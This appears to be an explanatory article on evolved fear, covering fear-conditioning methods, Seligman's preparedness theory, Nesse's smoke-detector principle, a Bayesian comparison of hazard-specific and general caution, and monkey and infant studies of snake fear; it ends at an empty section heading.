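# Prepared Fears: Is Evolved Caution Specific to Certain Hazards or General?

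## What a prepared fear is and how fear learning is measured

A prepared fear is one that a species learns unusually fast, or loses unusually slowly, because of its evolutionary history. Fear of snakes is the usual example. The American psychologist Martin Seligman proposed the idea in papers published in 1970 and 1971. Part of its appeal is that it explains the mismatch between what people fear and what is likely to kill them. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, point out that people are more likely to fear predators, heights and wide open spaces than weapons or motorcycles, even though the latter are the deadly objects they now meet most often. Marks and Nesse (1994), in *Fear and Fitness*, describe the same mismatch as two errors, too much fear of old dangers such as snakes and too little of new ones such as cars. A car is a modern hazard, meaning a danger too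 recent for evolution to have produced a specific response to it.

It is still unclear whether people inherit a caution specific to a few ancient dangers or a general distrust of anything unfamiliar. To find out, researchers need experiments that can create a small fear in the laboratory and detect it.

### A picture and a shock

Suppose a volunteer with electrodes on her hand watches a screen. Sometimes a picture of a house appears for a few seconds, and she gets a brief, uncomfortable electric shock as it disappears. A picture of a face appears just as often, but no shock ever follows it. At first, the two pictures affect her about equally. After several rounds, only the house makes her palms sweat, and it does so before the shock arrives.

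The shock is the unconditioned stimulus because it is unpleasant without any training. The house is the conditioned stimulus, a cue that comes to cause fear because something unpleasant has followed it. Sweating at the sight of the house is the conditioned response. The face is included for comparison because a volunteer who has just had a shock may be jumpy about everything. Only a difference between her responses to the house and the face shows that she has learned something about the house. If the experimenter stops the shocks but keeps showing the house, her response shrinks and eventually disappears, which is called extinction.

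*Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* lists three alternatives to shock that produce robust conditioning in people: blasts of air to the throat, loud noises and recordings of a woman screaming.

*Pavlovian threat learning shapes the kinematics of action* reports an experiment with 34 people. Their skin conductance rose by an average of 0.59 microsiemens (a unit of conductance) at a cue that predicted something unpleasant, and by 0.23 at a cue that did not. They also rated the first cue as much less pleasant. The difference in skin conductance is large, but responses to the threatening cue varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.50, nearly as big as the mean. People vary a great deal in how much they sweat, which is one reason small experiments of this kind can produce different results.

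### What sweating does and does not show

The skin conductance response is a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance. It occurs when the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, activates the sweat glands, because sweat conducts electricity. The response rises gradually and fades slowly, so experimenters have to space their pictures out to keep responses from overlapping. It is inexpensive and easy to record, but *EzySCR*, a paper on software for scoring these responses, notes that the type of neural activity they reflect is still unclear.

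Researchers often use the skin response as a measure of fear. According to *Using Translational Models of Fear Conditioning to Uncover Sex-Linked Factors Related to PTSD Risk*, it is a reliable index of conditioned fear but mainly measures arousal, which many things besides fear can cause. In a London doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Cultural Influences and Personal State on Electrodermal Orienting Responses*, Kartsounis (1982) showed students words for things that most of their peers feared but that they said they did not fear themselves. Under ordinary conditions, these words drew the same skin responses as neutral words. When the students were expecting an electric shock, the words drew larger responses that took longer to fade. The most likely explanation is that people who expect trouble pay more attention to anything associated with danger, and that the larger responses reflected this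 attention.

Studies of prepared fears use fear-relevant stimuli, such as snakes, which are cues thought to have signalled danger to our ancestors. If a picture of a snake produces more sweat than a picture of a flower, the snake may simply be more interesting. The experimenter therefore has to show that pairing the snake picture with shock makes people sweat more than the picture does by itself.

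In *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014) compared 16 people who could report which cue predicted the unpleasant event with 18 who could not. Only the 16 showed conditioned skin conductance responses. Conditioning of the startle reflex, which researchers usually measure as the strength of a blink, did not depend on this knowledge. The skin conductance result is disputed, because an earlier experiment with the same procedure had found conditioning in unaware people too. If Sevenster and colleagues are right, skin conductance, the most common measure of learned fear, largely reflects what people consciously expect, which makes it hard to use for testing whether some fears bypass conscious expectation.

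Other measures include heart rate, pupil size and people's own ratings. All of them measure fear indirectly, because the experimenter infers a hidden variable from its bodily or verbal expression (Bach et al., 2023).

### The rats that would not learn everything

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that the choice of cue hardly mattered in conditioning. Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who discovered conditioning, wrote that "any natural phenomenon chosen at will may be converted into a conditioned stimulus". Seligman later called this the assumption of equivalence of associability; others call it equipotentiality. The assumption had some support, since very different pairings give similar results, as Kartsounis notes. When a tone predicts shock, the sweating response spreads to neighbouring tones in much the same pattern as salivation spreads to neighbouring patches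 of skin when a touch predicts food. If the assumption held, psychologists could also learn about animals in general by studying a rat with a light and a lever.

Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, recounts that John Garcia looked for biological effects of low-dose radiation in the 1950s and found very few. His rats did drink less, but only in the radiation chamber, where the water came from plastic bottles. They drank normally in their home cages, which had glass bottles. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a faint taste, and that the rats had linked the taste with feeling ill.

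Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested this with thirsty rats that drank saccharin-sweetened water from a spout. Each lick also set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill, with X-rays or lithium chloride, and gave others a shock to the feet. Afterwards they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste but readily drank water accompanied by the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

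The crossover makes the result hard to explain away. If tastes were easier to learn about than lights, both groups would have avoided the taste more. If illness were a harsher punishment than shock, the sick rats would have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did. Several journals still rejected the paper, and one prominent learning theorist dismissed the findings as highly implausible. Garcia (1981) describes repeating the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets as the two cues and getting the same results.

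The sceptics had a point, because the experiment had no control groups. A recent shock might make a rat wary of lights and noises for a while, and illness might make it wary of tastes, without any real learning. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that such effects did occur but were brief. The effect of a shock on reactions to lights and noises was gone within five minutes. They then ran a version of the experiment in which these effects could not explain the results. Each rat had one training trial, in which either a light or a sweet taste came before either shock or illness. The next day it got the other punishment, with no cue, so every trained rat had experienced both before the test. Rats almost completely avoided a light that had been paired with shock and a taste that had been paired with illness. They showed no sign of learning the opposite pairings.

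These controls don't rule out one objection. The psychologist N. J. Mackintosh argued that the bias might come from experience rather than evolution, because a rat has had a lifetime of evidence that tastes go with changes inside the body and that sights and sounds go with changes at its surface. Even if he is right about the source of the bias, the old assumption that animals learn to associate any cue equally well with any outcome is false.

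Domjan points out that the experiment, usually remembered as a discovery about food, is equally a discovery about fear because its design is symmetrical. Rats readily associate pain at the skin with sights and sounds, but hardly at all with tastes. This preparation is very broad, since ancestral rats never encountered flashing drinking spouts. The experiment shows that evolution or early experience can bias learning towards a whole class of cues, but not whether any preparation is as specific as a readiness to fear snakes.

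### Seligman's theory

In 1966 Seligman ate sauce béarnaise on a steak, became violently sick about six hours later, and from then on found the sauce foul. Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, lists what puzzled him. The delay was far too long for ordinary conditioning. Only the sauce became disgusting, not the steak or the white plates. He had found out that a stomach flu was going around, so he knew the sauce had not made him sick, but it still tasted foul thirteen years later.

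In his 1970 paper, Seligman generalises from cases like this. Animals are prepared to learn some associations, unprepared for others and "contraprepared" for a few. Pigeons will start pecking a lit key even when pecking doesn't affect whether grain arrives. Cats have trouble learning to lick themselves to escape from a box, and dogs will not yawn for food. Seligman measures preparedness by the amount of input, such as the number of pairings, that an animal needs before it responds reliably. The less it needs, the better prepared it is. An animal that responds from the first presentation is at the extreme end of the scale, where learning shades into instinct.

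A year later he applied the scale to phobias. Seligman, in *Phobias and Preparedness* (1971, reprinted 2016), argued that the fears seen in the clinic look very little like the fears made in the laboratory, and he gave prepared fears four properties:

1. They are selective. Phobias cluster on a limited set of objects, whereas the old theory allowed any cue to become frightening.
2. People acquire them fast, sometimes in a single trial.
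3. They extinguish slowly. Ordinary conditioned fear fades quickly once the shocks stop.
4. They resist reasoning. Telling someone that the spider is harmless does not help much. Seligman was careful here and wrote only that such learning is "probably noncognitive".

Of these four properties, fast learning is the one Seligman used to define preparedness, so finding that a prepared fear is learned fast does not by itself support the theory. The theory is useful only if the other three properties occur along with fast learning. Experimenters went on to test whether they do, using pictures of snakes and spiders.

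The clinical observations that inspired the theory also fit it less well than they seem to. Seligman and a colleague predicted that phobias would mostly concern possible predators, unfamiliar places and the dark. Kartsounis compared this prediction with figures for phobic patients at the Maudsley, a psychiatric hospital in London. About 60% had agoraphobia, a fear of going out alone, shopping or travelling, and only 3% had an animal phobia. Agoraphobia also usually develops gradually, which does not fit learning in a single trial. Animal phobias may be common among people who never see a psychiatrist, so the 3% is weak evidence about fear in general, but it does show that fears of snakes and spiders are convenient examples rather than typical phobias.

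### Three things that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "evolved fear" tend not to distinguish between a fear that is present without learning, a readiness to learn a fear, and general caution towards anything unfamiliar or uncertain.

An anecdote shows how hard they can be to separate. In 1930 the psychologist C. W. Valentine described twice blowing a loud wooden whistle behind his one-year-old daughter as she reached for a pair of opera glasses. She showed no fear. The same afternoon he showed her a woolly caterpillar, and she turned away at once in some distress. When he blew the whistle as she looked at it again, she screamed. Later writers cited this as evidence for prepared learning. But as Kartsounis explains, drawing on a critique by Dennis Delprato, the girl was already uneasy before the whistle blew, and Valentine never reported that the caterpillar alone frightened her more afterwards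 than it had at first. So there is no good evidence that she learned anything. She may have had an unlearned fear of caterpillars or, if she had never seen one before, may just have disliked a strange moving object.

An unlearned fear should appear the first time an animal sees the hazard, without any relevant experience. A readiness to learn a fear may not be visible then, but it can be detected when one cue becomes frightening after less training than another. For example, Cook and Mineka (1989) found that monkeys who watched videotapes came to fear toy snakes but not flowers. Animals with this readiness can still learn other fears, though Ohman and Mineka expect fears of arbitrary cues to be harder to learn or less permanent.

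General caution also appears on first encounter, but it applies to harmless novelties as much as to dangerous ones, and it fades as the thing becomes familiar. Rats are reluctant to swallow anything with a new flavour, which is a form of neophobia (avoidance of the new). Domjan found that they become even more reluctant while they are ill. So even the classic evidence for specific learning comes from animals that were already wary of new tastes.

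### Two hypotheses about a danger nobody has met

We can frame the central question in terms of a prior, which is the probability given to an event before any experience of it. Here the event is harm from some object. An animal that hangs back from an object it has never touched is behaving as if its prior for harm were high, though it presumably doesn't calculate one.

If caution is specific to certain hazards, the prior expectation of danger is high for things with particular features, such as a snake's shape, and low for everything else, however unfamiliar. If caution is general, the prior starts high for anything new and falls with each harmless encounter.

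Suppose a person who has never heard of electricity comes across a bare live wire. If caution is hazard-specific, she should not hesitate to touch it unless it is coiled like a snake. If she gets a shock and survives, she should learn to fear the wire, and later lose that fear, at the ordinary rates. If caution is general, she should hesitate before touching the wire, and hesitate just as long before touching a piece of harmless tubing that is equally unfamiliar. Her hesitation should also be gone after she has walked past the wire every day for a year, even though the wire is no safer than before.

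Hazard-specific and general caution explain equally well why hardly anyone has a phobia of electrical sockets, a fact often cited as evidence for prepared fears. Sockets may not be among the dangers people evolved to fear, as the hazard-specific hypothesis holds, or people may be generally cautious but unafraid of sockets because most have lived with them in every room since infancy and almost never come to harm. The same goes for cars. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers need to see how people and animals treat things that are both new to them and unlike any ancient danger.

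Evolved caution could be partly specific and partly general. Nesse holds that natural selection only "partially differentiated" the kinds of anxiety that go with different dangers, so the specific fears would still share a good deal of wariness. Seligman's own list also hints at this. Animals could in principle have evolved to recognize predators by their shapes and sounds, but "unfamiliar places" have nothing in common except that the animal has not been there before.

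## Why natural selection would favour ready-made fears

Whether its caution is specific or general, an animal that runs from something harmless wastes energy and may lose a meal. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse works out when caution is worth these losses. He imagines an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud to be a mouse but not loud enough that it must be a lion.

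Suppose that running away costs c, and that an attack costs L if the impala does nothing to avoid it. If it runs, it pays c whether or not there is a lion. If it stays, it pays L when there is a lion and nothing when there isn't. When the probability of a lion is p, staying therefore costs p × L on average. Running is cheaper when p × L is greater than c, or equivalently when

p > c/L

This assumes that running gives complete protection. If it only reduces the damage, L should be the damage it prevents, so a defence that works half as well is worth using only if the danger is at least twice as probable.

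Nesse puts the energy used in a panicked flight at 300 kilocalories and the average loss from an attack at 300,000. The threshold c/L is then 0.001, so the impala should run from any noise that has more than a one in a thousand chance of coming from a lion. Impalas could evolve to behave this way without doing the calculation, as long as those that ran at about the right loudness left more offspring than jumpier or calmer ones.

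### Why most alarms should be false

Suppose the impala runs a thousand times from noises that only just reach the threshold. On average, one noise comes from a lion and the other 999 are false alarms. An impala that ignored all thousand noises would do no better, because the one attack would do it as much harm as all the running. Nesse and the biologist George Williams named this the smoke-detector principle in 1994. People put up with a detector that goes off when they burn toast because the alternative is one that might stay silent in a fire. Nesse recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he "could not at first believe" his calculations.

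The figure of 999 applies only to the faintest noise worth running from. Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so false alarms make up a smaller share of the impala's runs overall. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) gives the example of a 100-calorie response that prevents a 10,000-calorie loss and concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but this is true only of responses right at the threshold.

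In a fuller calculation in his earlier paper, he treats harmless and dangerous noises as two overlapping bell curves, with averages two standard deviations apart, and assumes that an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as running away. If half of all noises are dangerous, the best policy is to run from nearly everything, and half of all runs are false alarms. If only a tenth are dangerous, 89% of runs are false alarms. Sharper hearing, which puts the averages four standard deviations apart, only lowers that share to 65%. Most alarms should therefore be false when running is much less harmful than being caught and most noises are harmless, but the exact proportion depends on the animal's surroundings and senses.

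### When a built-in prior beats learning

The threshold is useful only to an animal that has an estimate of p. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, point out that most models of this kind assume the animal knows how cues relate to danger. A real animal must either learn this or inherit it as a prior. Selection favours inheriting it under two main conditions.

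One condition for natural selection to favour a ready-made fear is that the cue keeps its meaning across generations. If long, legless, scaly animals were dangerous for thousands of generations, then animals that kept their distance at first sight would have left more descendants. If the dangers change every few generations, an inherited fear will often be out of date, and the young do better to learn for themselves what is dangerous. Meacham and Bergstrom accept that natural selection may be able to encode the link between a cue and a danger in the genome, but only if the environment is uniform and extremely stable.

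Natural selection would also favour ready-made fears because an animal may die before it can learn from its mistakes. Suppose that a careless encounter with a snake is fatal one time in ten, and that an animal needs ten encounters to learn to stay away. Its chance of surviving all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Even when a danger is less deadly, an animal may meet it too rarely to learn from it. An animal that sees two snakes in its life has almost no evidence about snakes, although its ancestors may have met thousands.

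Learning can be a disadvantage even when the lessons are safe. Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015), in *Experimental Evolution and Economics*, describe work by Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki in which fruit flies evolved to learn better but then did worse than other flies in competition for survival.

When a cue is only partly reliable, selection may favour a readiness to learn a fear rather than fear at first sight. Many snakes are harmless, for example, and an animal that fled from all of them would waste a lot of effort. A readiness to learn doesn't require a separate mechanism for fear. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* describes how evolution can tune a single process of associative learning to pick up some kinds of information better than others.

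### Two agents and a socket

To compare hazard-specific caution with general caution, suppose that being harmed by an object is 1,000 times as bad as avoiding it, so the threshold for avoiding it is a 0.001 probability of harm. Two agents follow the same rule but start with different priors.

A prior of this kind is usually written Beta(*a*, *b*), a distribution over possible values of an unknown probability. An agent with this prior behaves roughly as if it had already had *a* harmful encounters and *b* safe ones. Its estimate of the chance of harm next time is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each harmful encounter adds one to *a*, and each safe one adds one to *b*.

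| Agent and object | Prior | Starting estimate of harm | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-specific agent, snake | Beta(1, 19) | 1/20 = 0.05 | Flees |
| Hazard-specific agent, anything else | Beta(1, 9999) | 1/10,000 = 0.0001 | Approaches |
| General agent, any new thing | Beta(1, 199) | 1/200 = 0.005 | Avoids |

The hazard-specific agent runs from its first snake because its estimate is 50 times the threshold, but it puts its fingers in the first electrical socket it finds. If it gets a shock every time and survives, its estimate after nine shocks is 10/10,009, just below 0.001, so it tries again. The tenth shock raises the estimate to 11/10,010, or about 0.0011, and it starts to avoid the socket. Every thousand safe encounters would delay this by about one more shock.

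The general agent avoids the socket from the start, but it also avoids spoons and umbrellas. After s safe encounters with a spoon, its estimate of harm is 1/(200 + s). This falls to exactly 0.001 when s is 800, so the agent needs more than 800 safe encounters before it prefers picking up the spoon to avoiding it. At one encounter a day, that takes over two years, and the agent has to repeat the process for the umbrella.

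A generally cautious agent that avoids a harmless object 800 times loses 800 units, nearly as much as it would lose by being harmed once. The hazard-specific agent loses 10,000 from its ten shocks. On these figures, general caution loses less only if there is at least one new thing as dangerous as the socket for every twelve harmless ones. The numbers are invented, but in any version of the example, which policy is better depends heavily on how often new things are dangerous.

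The hazard-specific agent takes ten shocks because it is confident in its estimate, as well as because the estimate is low, so hazard-specific caution can exist without so many shocks. Its prior, Beta(1, 9999), carries the weight of 10,000 earlier encounters. An agent with the prior Beta(0.01, 99.99) has the same starting estimate, 0.0001, but its prior carries the weight of only 100. One shock raises its estimate to 1.01/101, or 0.01, and it never touches the socket again. Confidence also affects how long general caution lasts. An agent with the prior Beta(0.05, 9.95) starts out exactly as wary as the general agent in the table, but loses its wariness after just over 40 safe encounters instead of 800.

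Natural selection could therefore act on how high an animal's initial estimate of danger is or on how easily experience changes it. Seligman defined preparedness by how few pairings an animal needs to learn an association, which is a measure of how easily the estimate changes. A monkey that is calm when it first sees a snake but afraid after one bad experience has a low initial estimate that changes easily.

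### How avoidance sustains itself

The general agent needs 800 safe encounters with a spoon, but it won't have any if it avoids spoons. Its estimate will then stay at 0.005 for life unless it gets evidence in some other way, perhaps by watching another agent use a spoon.

Better learning does not fully solve this problem, as Meacham and Bergstrom show with a model of a fox that finds burrows. Each burrow contains either a rabbit, from which the fox gains 1, or a badger, from which it loses 1. A quarter of burrows contain badgers in a good environment, and three-quarters do in a bad one. The fox at first considers the two environments equally likely, and it can learn what a burrow contains only by digging. They calculated the best policy, allowing for a 5% chance at each step that the fox dies of something else. Under that policy, a fox that finds a badger, then a rabbit, then two more badgers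 should stop digging for good.

Some foxes in good environments have this sort of bad luck early on. After 20 chances to dig, 11.1% of foxes in the good environment wrongly believed that it was probably bad, while only 0.2% of those in the bad environment wrongly believed it was good. Foxes that are too optimistic keep digging and discover their mistake, but those that are too pessimistic stop digging and so get no more evidence. Making foxes more willing to dig would correct some of the pessimists, but it would lower the average payoff.

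The asymmetry depends partly on the assumption that badgers injure foxes without killing them. If badgers killed foxes, there would still be few overconfident foxes left, but this would be because many had died before they could correct their mistake.

Clinicians see something similar in people. Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, describe how avoidance keeps anxious patients from confronting mistaken beliefs about threats, and so maintains their anxiety. Exposure therapy works by having patients face what they have been avoiding. Nesse notes that brief exposures don't cure simple phobias, but exposures lasting many minutes to hours reliably do.

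### What the example leaves out

The two agents look only one step ahead. An agent that planned further ahead would sometimes touch an object that looked slightly too risky, because learning that it was safe would help on every later occasion. Meacham and Bergstrom's fox will likewise dig at an expected loss if the information is valuable enough.

Both agents also learn about each object separately. A real animal that had found fifty kitchen utensils harmless would presumably be less worried by the next one. Some young animals start out wary of almost everything, but they can relax about whole categories without having to learn about every object in them.

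The example also assumes that the animal always has the same amount to lose. A starving animal has more to lose by leaving its food, so its threshold for running should be higher. Nesse also expects repeated harmless encounters to raise the threshold and a run of narrow escapes to lower it. He suggests that this adjustment can go wrong in panic disorder, when people react to a false alarm as though they had met a real predator. Their threshold then drops, which makes another false alarm more likely.

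Finally, the agents can only approach or avoid, whereas many real defences come in degrees. A slightly anxious animal can keep eating while it watches the bush. Nesse argues that the first small amount of a defence usually provides the most protection. If too little defence is far more harmful than too much, an animal that can't judge the right amount exactly should err on the high side. An animal capable of graded caution would lose much less by being generally wary than an agent that must give up spoons altogether.

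### Can anyone test this?

Critics often complain that evolutionary explanations of fear are untestable stories, because it is easy to imagine ancestors who benefited from any widespread fear. The biologist Aimee Dunlap partly agrees. *UMSL scholar examines evolution of learning*, a university press release (Lopez, 2014), quotes her as calling earlier explanations of prepared learning "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking".

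Anyone free to choose the value of L can use the smoke-detector principle's formula to justify almost any amount of anxiety, and Nesse could not find data for any biological defence on how far real danger signals overlap with harmless noise. Meacham and Bergstrom also point out that about 15% of people have an anxiety disorder at some time in their lives, and that the principle does not readily explain why only some people develop one.

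The claim that reliable cues favour prepared learning is easier to test, because it predicts what should happen when a cue's reliability changes. Dunlap and David Stephens changed the reliability of cues for fruit flies, using experimental evolution. Burnham and colleagues use the example of a bird's beak to explain how this method differs from ordinary breeding. A breeder who mates the birds with the biggest beaks can learn whether beak size is heritable, but not why big beaks evolved in nature. In experimental evolution, the researcher gives some populations large seeds and others small seeds, lets the birds breed, and sees whether their beaks diverge.

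In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014), Dunlap and Stephens used quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid, in place of seeds, and varied how well colour and odour predicted it. Odour reliably predicted the quinine in some populations, and colour did in others. The experiment first appeared in Dunlap-Lehtilä's 2009 doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, which describes a full factorial design, meaning that the reliability of each cue varied independently of the other's.

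After 40 generations, flies from environments where odour was the reliable cue learned about odour better than about colour, and flies from environments where colour was reliable did the reverse. Garcia's rats showed a similar crossover, but in this experiment the researchers controlled the evolutionary history, so they did not have to guess at it.

Another experiment in the thesis tested, over 30 generations, when learning evolves at all. Dunlap varied how reliable a fly's own experience was and how fixed the best action was. In theory, selection should favour learning when the best action changes over time but experience is a good guide to it, and an unlearned response when the best action is always the same. She found that whether the flies evolved to learn did depend on the combination of these two factors.

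Evolved learning biases also affect behaviour unrelated to danger. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals can do without prior experience, lists the flies alongside foraging birds that learn more readily to move on after finding food than to return to the same spot.

Fruit flies are very different from people, and Burnham and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They estimate that about 145,000 human generations, at 20 years each, separate us from Lucy, a fossil of an early human relative. The forty generations in the fly experiment would take humans only 800 years. Some biologists prefer computer simulations because artificial agents can evolve for as long as the researcher likes. But for the question of whether selection can produce prepared learning, the result is more impressive because the flies' biases changed in so little time.

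It is harder to generalise from odours to snakes. The flies evolved a bias towards a whole sense, much like the rats' readiness to link taste with illness, and the punishment was a bitter taste, not death. If the same process gave primates a specific fear of snakes, or a readiness to learn one, experimenters should be able to detect it in monkeys that have never met a snake.

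## Snakes: what monkeys and infants notice and learn

Rhesus monkeys that grew up in the wild are usually terrified of snakes, while those raised in a laboratory generally are not. So if rhesus monkeys inherit anything about snakes, it is more likely a readiness to learn the fear than the fear itself. In the 1980s the psychologists Michael Cook and Susan Mineka studied this at the Harlow Primate Laboratory in Wisconsin, using monkeys that had never encountered a snake.

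Researchers first had laboratory-reared monkeys watch a wild-reared monkey react to a snake. Most of the observers that had been unafraid soon became intensely afraid, and they still were three months later. The more frightened the monkey they watched, the more fear they learned. Psychologists call this observational conditioning. An animal learns to fear something by watching another animal react to it with fear, which is much safer than learning about snakes by being bitten.

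This could simply mean that monkeys learn to fear whatever frightens other monkeys. To test this, Cook and Mineka needed a monkey that would show exactly the same terror of something harmless. Monkeys are not afraid of flowers, so they edited videotapes to make a monkey appear terrified of them.

### The edited videotapes

Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, filmed two monkeys reacting fearfully to a live snake or a very large toy one. One was a 32-year-old that had spent about five years in the wild in India, and the other was a 7-year-old raised in the laboratory that had learned her fear by watching another monkey. They then replaced the snake in the footage with either a smaller toy snake or a pair of silk flowers, so that both groups of observers saw the same fear with a different apparent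 cause.

Cook and Mineka tested each of the 22 observer monkeys with toy snakes or silk flowers before and after it watched the tapes. The monkey sat facing an open plastic box and had to reach over whatever was inside to get a treat from a ledge at the back. The researchers timed the reach, up to a limit of 60 seconds, and scored twelve signs of disturbance, such as clutching the cage, grimacing and looking away.

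The monkeys watched two tapes in each of 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Each tape lasted about eight minutes and included six one-minute scenes of a monkey showing fear. In shorter scenes, the same monkey calmly reached over a wooden block.

At the start, both groups of monkeys took the food quickly. After the tapes, the monkeys that had watched another monkey's fear of snakes took much longer to reach over a toy snake than over a block, and were more disturbed while they did it. The monkeys that had watched nearly two and a half hours of another monkey's terror at flowers reached over the flowers as readily as before.

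Further tests in a different apparatus indicated that the snake group had learned as much as they were going to by the end of the fourth of the 12 sessions, after watching 48 minutes of fear. This is much more than the single trial Seligman had in mind, although Cook and Mineka did not test the monkeys any sooner.

### A crocodile and a rabbit

Flowers are not a very good comparison for snakes because flowers aren't animals. In a second experiment, Cook and Mineka used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit with 20 other laboratory-reared monkeys. In a pilot study, wild-reared monkeys had feared the toy crocodile but not toy rabbits, and laboratory-reared monkeys had feared neither.

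This time every observer saw both toys. One group watched a tape of a monkey that was terrified of the crocodile and calm with the rabbit, and the other group watched the reverse. The first group came to fear the crocodile but not the rabbit. The second group feared neither toy and was a little less disturbed by the rabbit than before.

The design also deals with the problem in Garcia and Koelling's experiment that a fright can make an animal jumpy without any real learning. The monkeys in the second group saw as much fear and as much of the crocodile as the first group did, but never the two together, and they stayed calm about the crocodile.

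The statistical evidence is reasonably good for experiments of this size. If the toy on the tape had made no difference, a difference in reaching times this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 40 experiments with snakes and flowers, and fewer than 1 in 200 with the crocodile and rabbit.

In a companion experiment, Cook and Mineka tested whether the monkeys had trouble learning about flowers on a screen by having the videotaped objects signal food instead of danger. The monkeys learned about flowers roughly as fast as they learned about toy snakes. Like Garcia's rats, they could learn about either cue, but they readily linked only the snakes with fear.

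### What the monkeys inherited

The monkeys' low initial estimate of danger therefore rose easily for snakes but hardly at all for flowers. This is evidence of hazard-specific learning, not of a hazard-specific reaction at first sight.

The first round of tests also showed little sign of a strong distrust of anything unfamiliar. The observers had never seen a snake, a flower, a crocodile or a rabbit, but in the first experiment they reached over these objects about as quickly as over the familiar wooden blocks. But the monkeys had spent two to four weeks learning that it was safe to reach over objects in that box, so the tests may have missed a wariness that they would have shown elsewhere.

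Whatever the monkeys inherited is not specific to snakes, since it also applies to a toy crocodile. Cook and Mineka admit that there is little direct evidence that snakes preyed on rhesus monkeys, and even less that crocodiles did. They suggest the monkeys may be prepared to fear reptiles in general, or may respond to the crocodile because it resembles a snake. They propose repeating the experiment with turtles, which presumably never preyed on monkeys, and with primates that evolved without dangerous snakes.

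The toys rule out some theories about which features matter. People say they fear sliminess, speed and sudden movement in animals, but a rubber snake lying in a box has none of these traits. The toy snakes were also duller in colour than the flowers, at least to human eyes.

The experiments have several weaknesses. They used few objects, so the conclusion about animals depends on one crocodile and one rabbit. The last test came only two to five days after the last tape. None of the monkeys learned to fear flowers or rabbits, so nobody could test Seligman's third property by comparing how fast the different fears faded.

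Another problem is that all the fear on the tapes was fear of snakes. If rhesus monkeys react to snakes in a distinctive way, perhaps by staring from a certain distance, the filmed reaction would have fitted a toy snake better than a flower. Cook and Mineka note that frightened monkeys behave similarly towards snakes and crocodiles, but the problem remains, because the filmed reaction would then also have fitted the crocodile better than the rabbit.

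Finally, the television blocked the experimenters' view, so they could not record how closely the observer monkeys watched. If monkeys look harder at snakes than at flowers, they might learn more from the snake tapes for that reason alone. The experiment with food counts against this, because extra attention should have helped the monkeys learn about snakes there too. Still, a good deal of evidence suggests that primates notice snakes unusually fast.

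### Snake detection theory

In 2006 the anthropologist Lynne Isbell proposed that snakes shaped the way primates see. According to her snake detection theory, large constrictors hunted early primates, and venomous snakes later killed them with defensive bites. Primates that noticed a motionless snake sooner were more likely to survive, and over millions of years this improved their vision. The lemurs of Madagascar, which did not evolve alongside dangerous venomous snakes, see less sharply than monkeys do. This fits the theory, but lemurs also differ from monkeys in many other ways, including that many of them are active at night.

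*Why Are Some Snakes More Terrifying and What Is Behind the Fear?* (Frynta, Janovcová and colleagues, 2025) describes the pathway proposed by the theory's supporters. Signals travel from the eye to the pulvinar, a relay deep in the brain, and then to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. This route bypasses the visual cortex, which analyses images in detail, so it would be quick but crude. Öhman and Mineka included a similar shortcut in their proposed fear module.

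The most direct evidence comes from electrodes in monkeys' brains. *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?* (Coelho, Suttiwan and colleagues, 2019) summarises recordings in which neurons in the pulvinar responded to pictures of snakes within 50 milliseconds, sooner than to faces or geometrical shapes. Visual processing as a whole takes about 100 to 150 milliseconds in people.

An early response to a snake picture might be a response to its contrast or fine detail rather than to the snake. Photographs of snakes often differ from other photographs in these features, and both affect how fast the visual system works. Coelho and colleagues complain that most studies of snake detection did not control for such differences. They also see no clear evidence yet that the shortcut past the cortex does anything useful in primates. Biondi, Gomes and colleagues (2024) reviewed the criticisms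 but think the evidence does point to a set of structures below the cortex that help detect snakes quickly. They concede that these structures have so many connections with the cortex that it is difficult to say what each contributes.

### Finding the snake in the picture

Most of the evidence about people comes from visual search tasks, in which a volunteer looks at a grid of pictures and presses a key when they find the odd one out. Adults find a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes, and the psychologists Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache found a similar pattern in young children. They also found that babies aged 8 to 14 months turned to look at snakes sooner than at flowers.

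Coelho and colleagues object that flowers and mushrooms, the usual comparison, behave like inanimate objects. People notice changes to animals faster than changes to objects, even ones that can move, such as cars. Many of the experiments that supporters cite may therefore show only that people notice animals quickly. This can't be the whole explanation because, as Coelho and colleagues acknowledge, people also find snakes faster than birds.

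Curves might explain part of the advantage. People find a curved line among straight ones faster than a straight line among curved ones. But according to Frynta and colleagues, later experiments showed that a curved shape is not enough, and researchers turned to scales. In one of the few tests in the wild, Isbell and a colleague found that vervet monkeys detected snakes by their scales and remembered where the snakes had been.

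A faster key press also doesn't necessarily mean faster detection. The psychologist Anders Flykt and his colleagues studied people who were afraid of snakes or spiders, and concluded that they pressed the key sooner mainly because their muscles were readier to act, not because they had seen the animal earlier. People also spot guns quickly, which theories about ancient predators cannot explain.

### Wide pupils in six-month-olds

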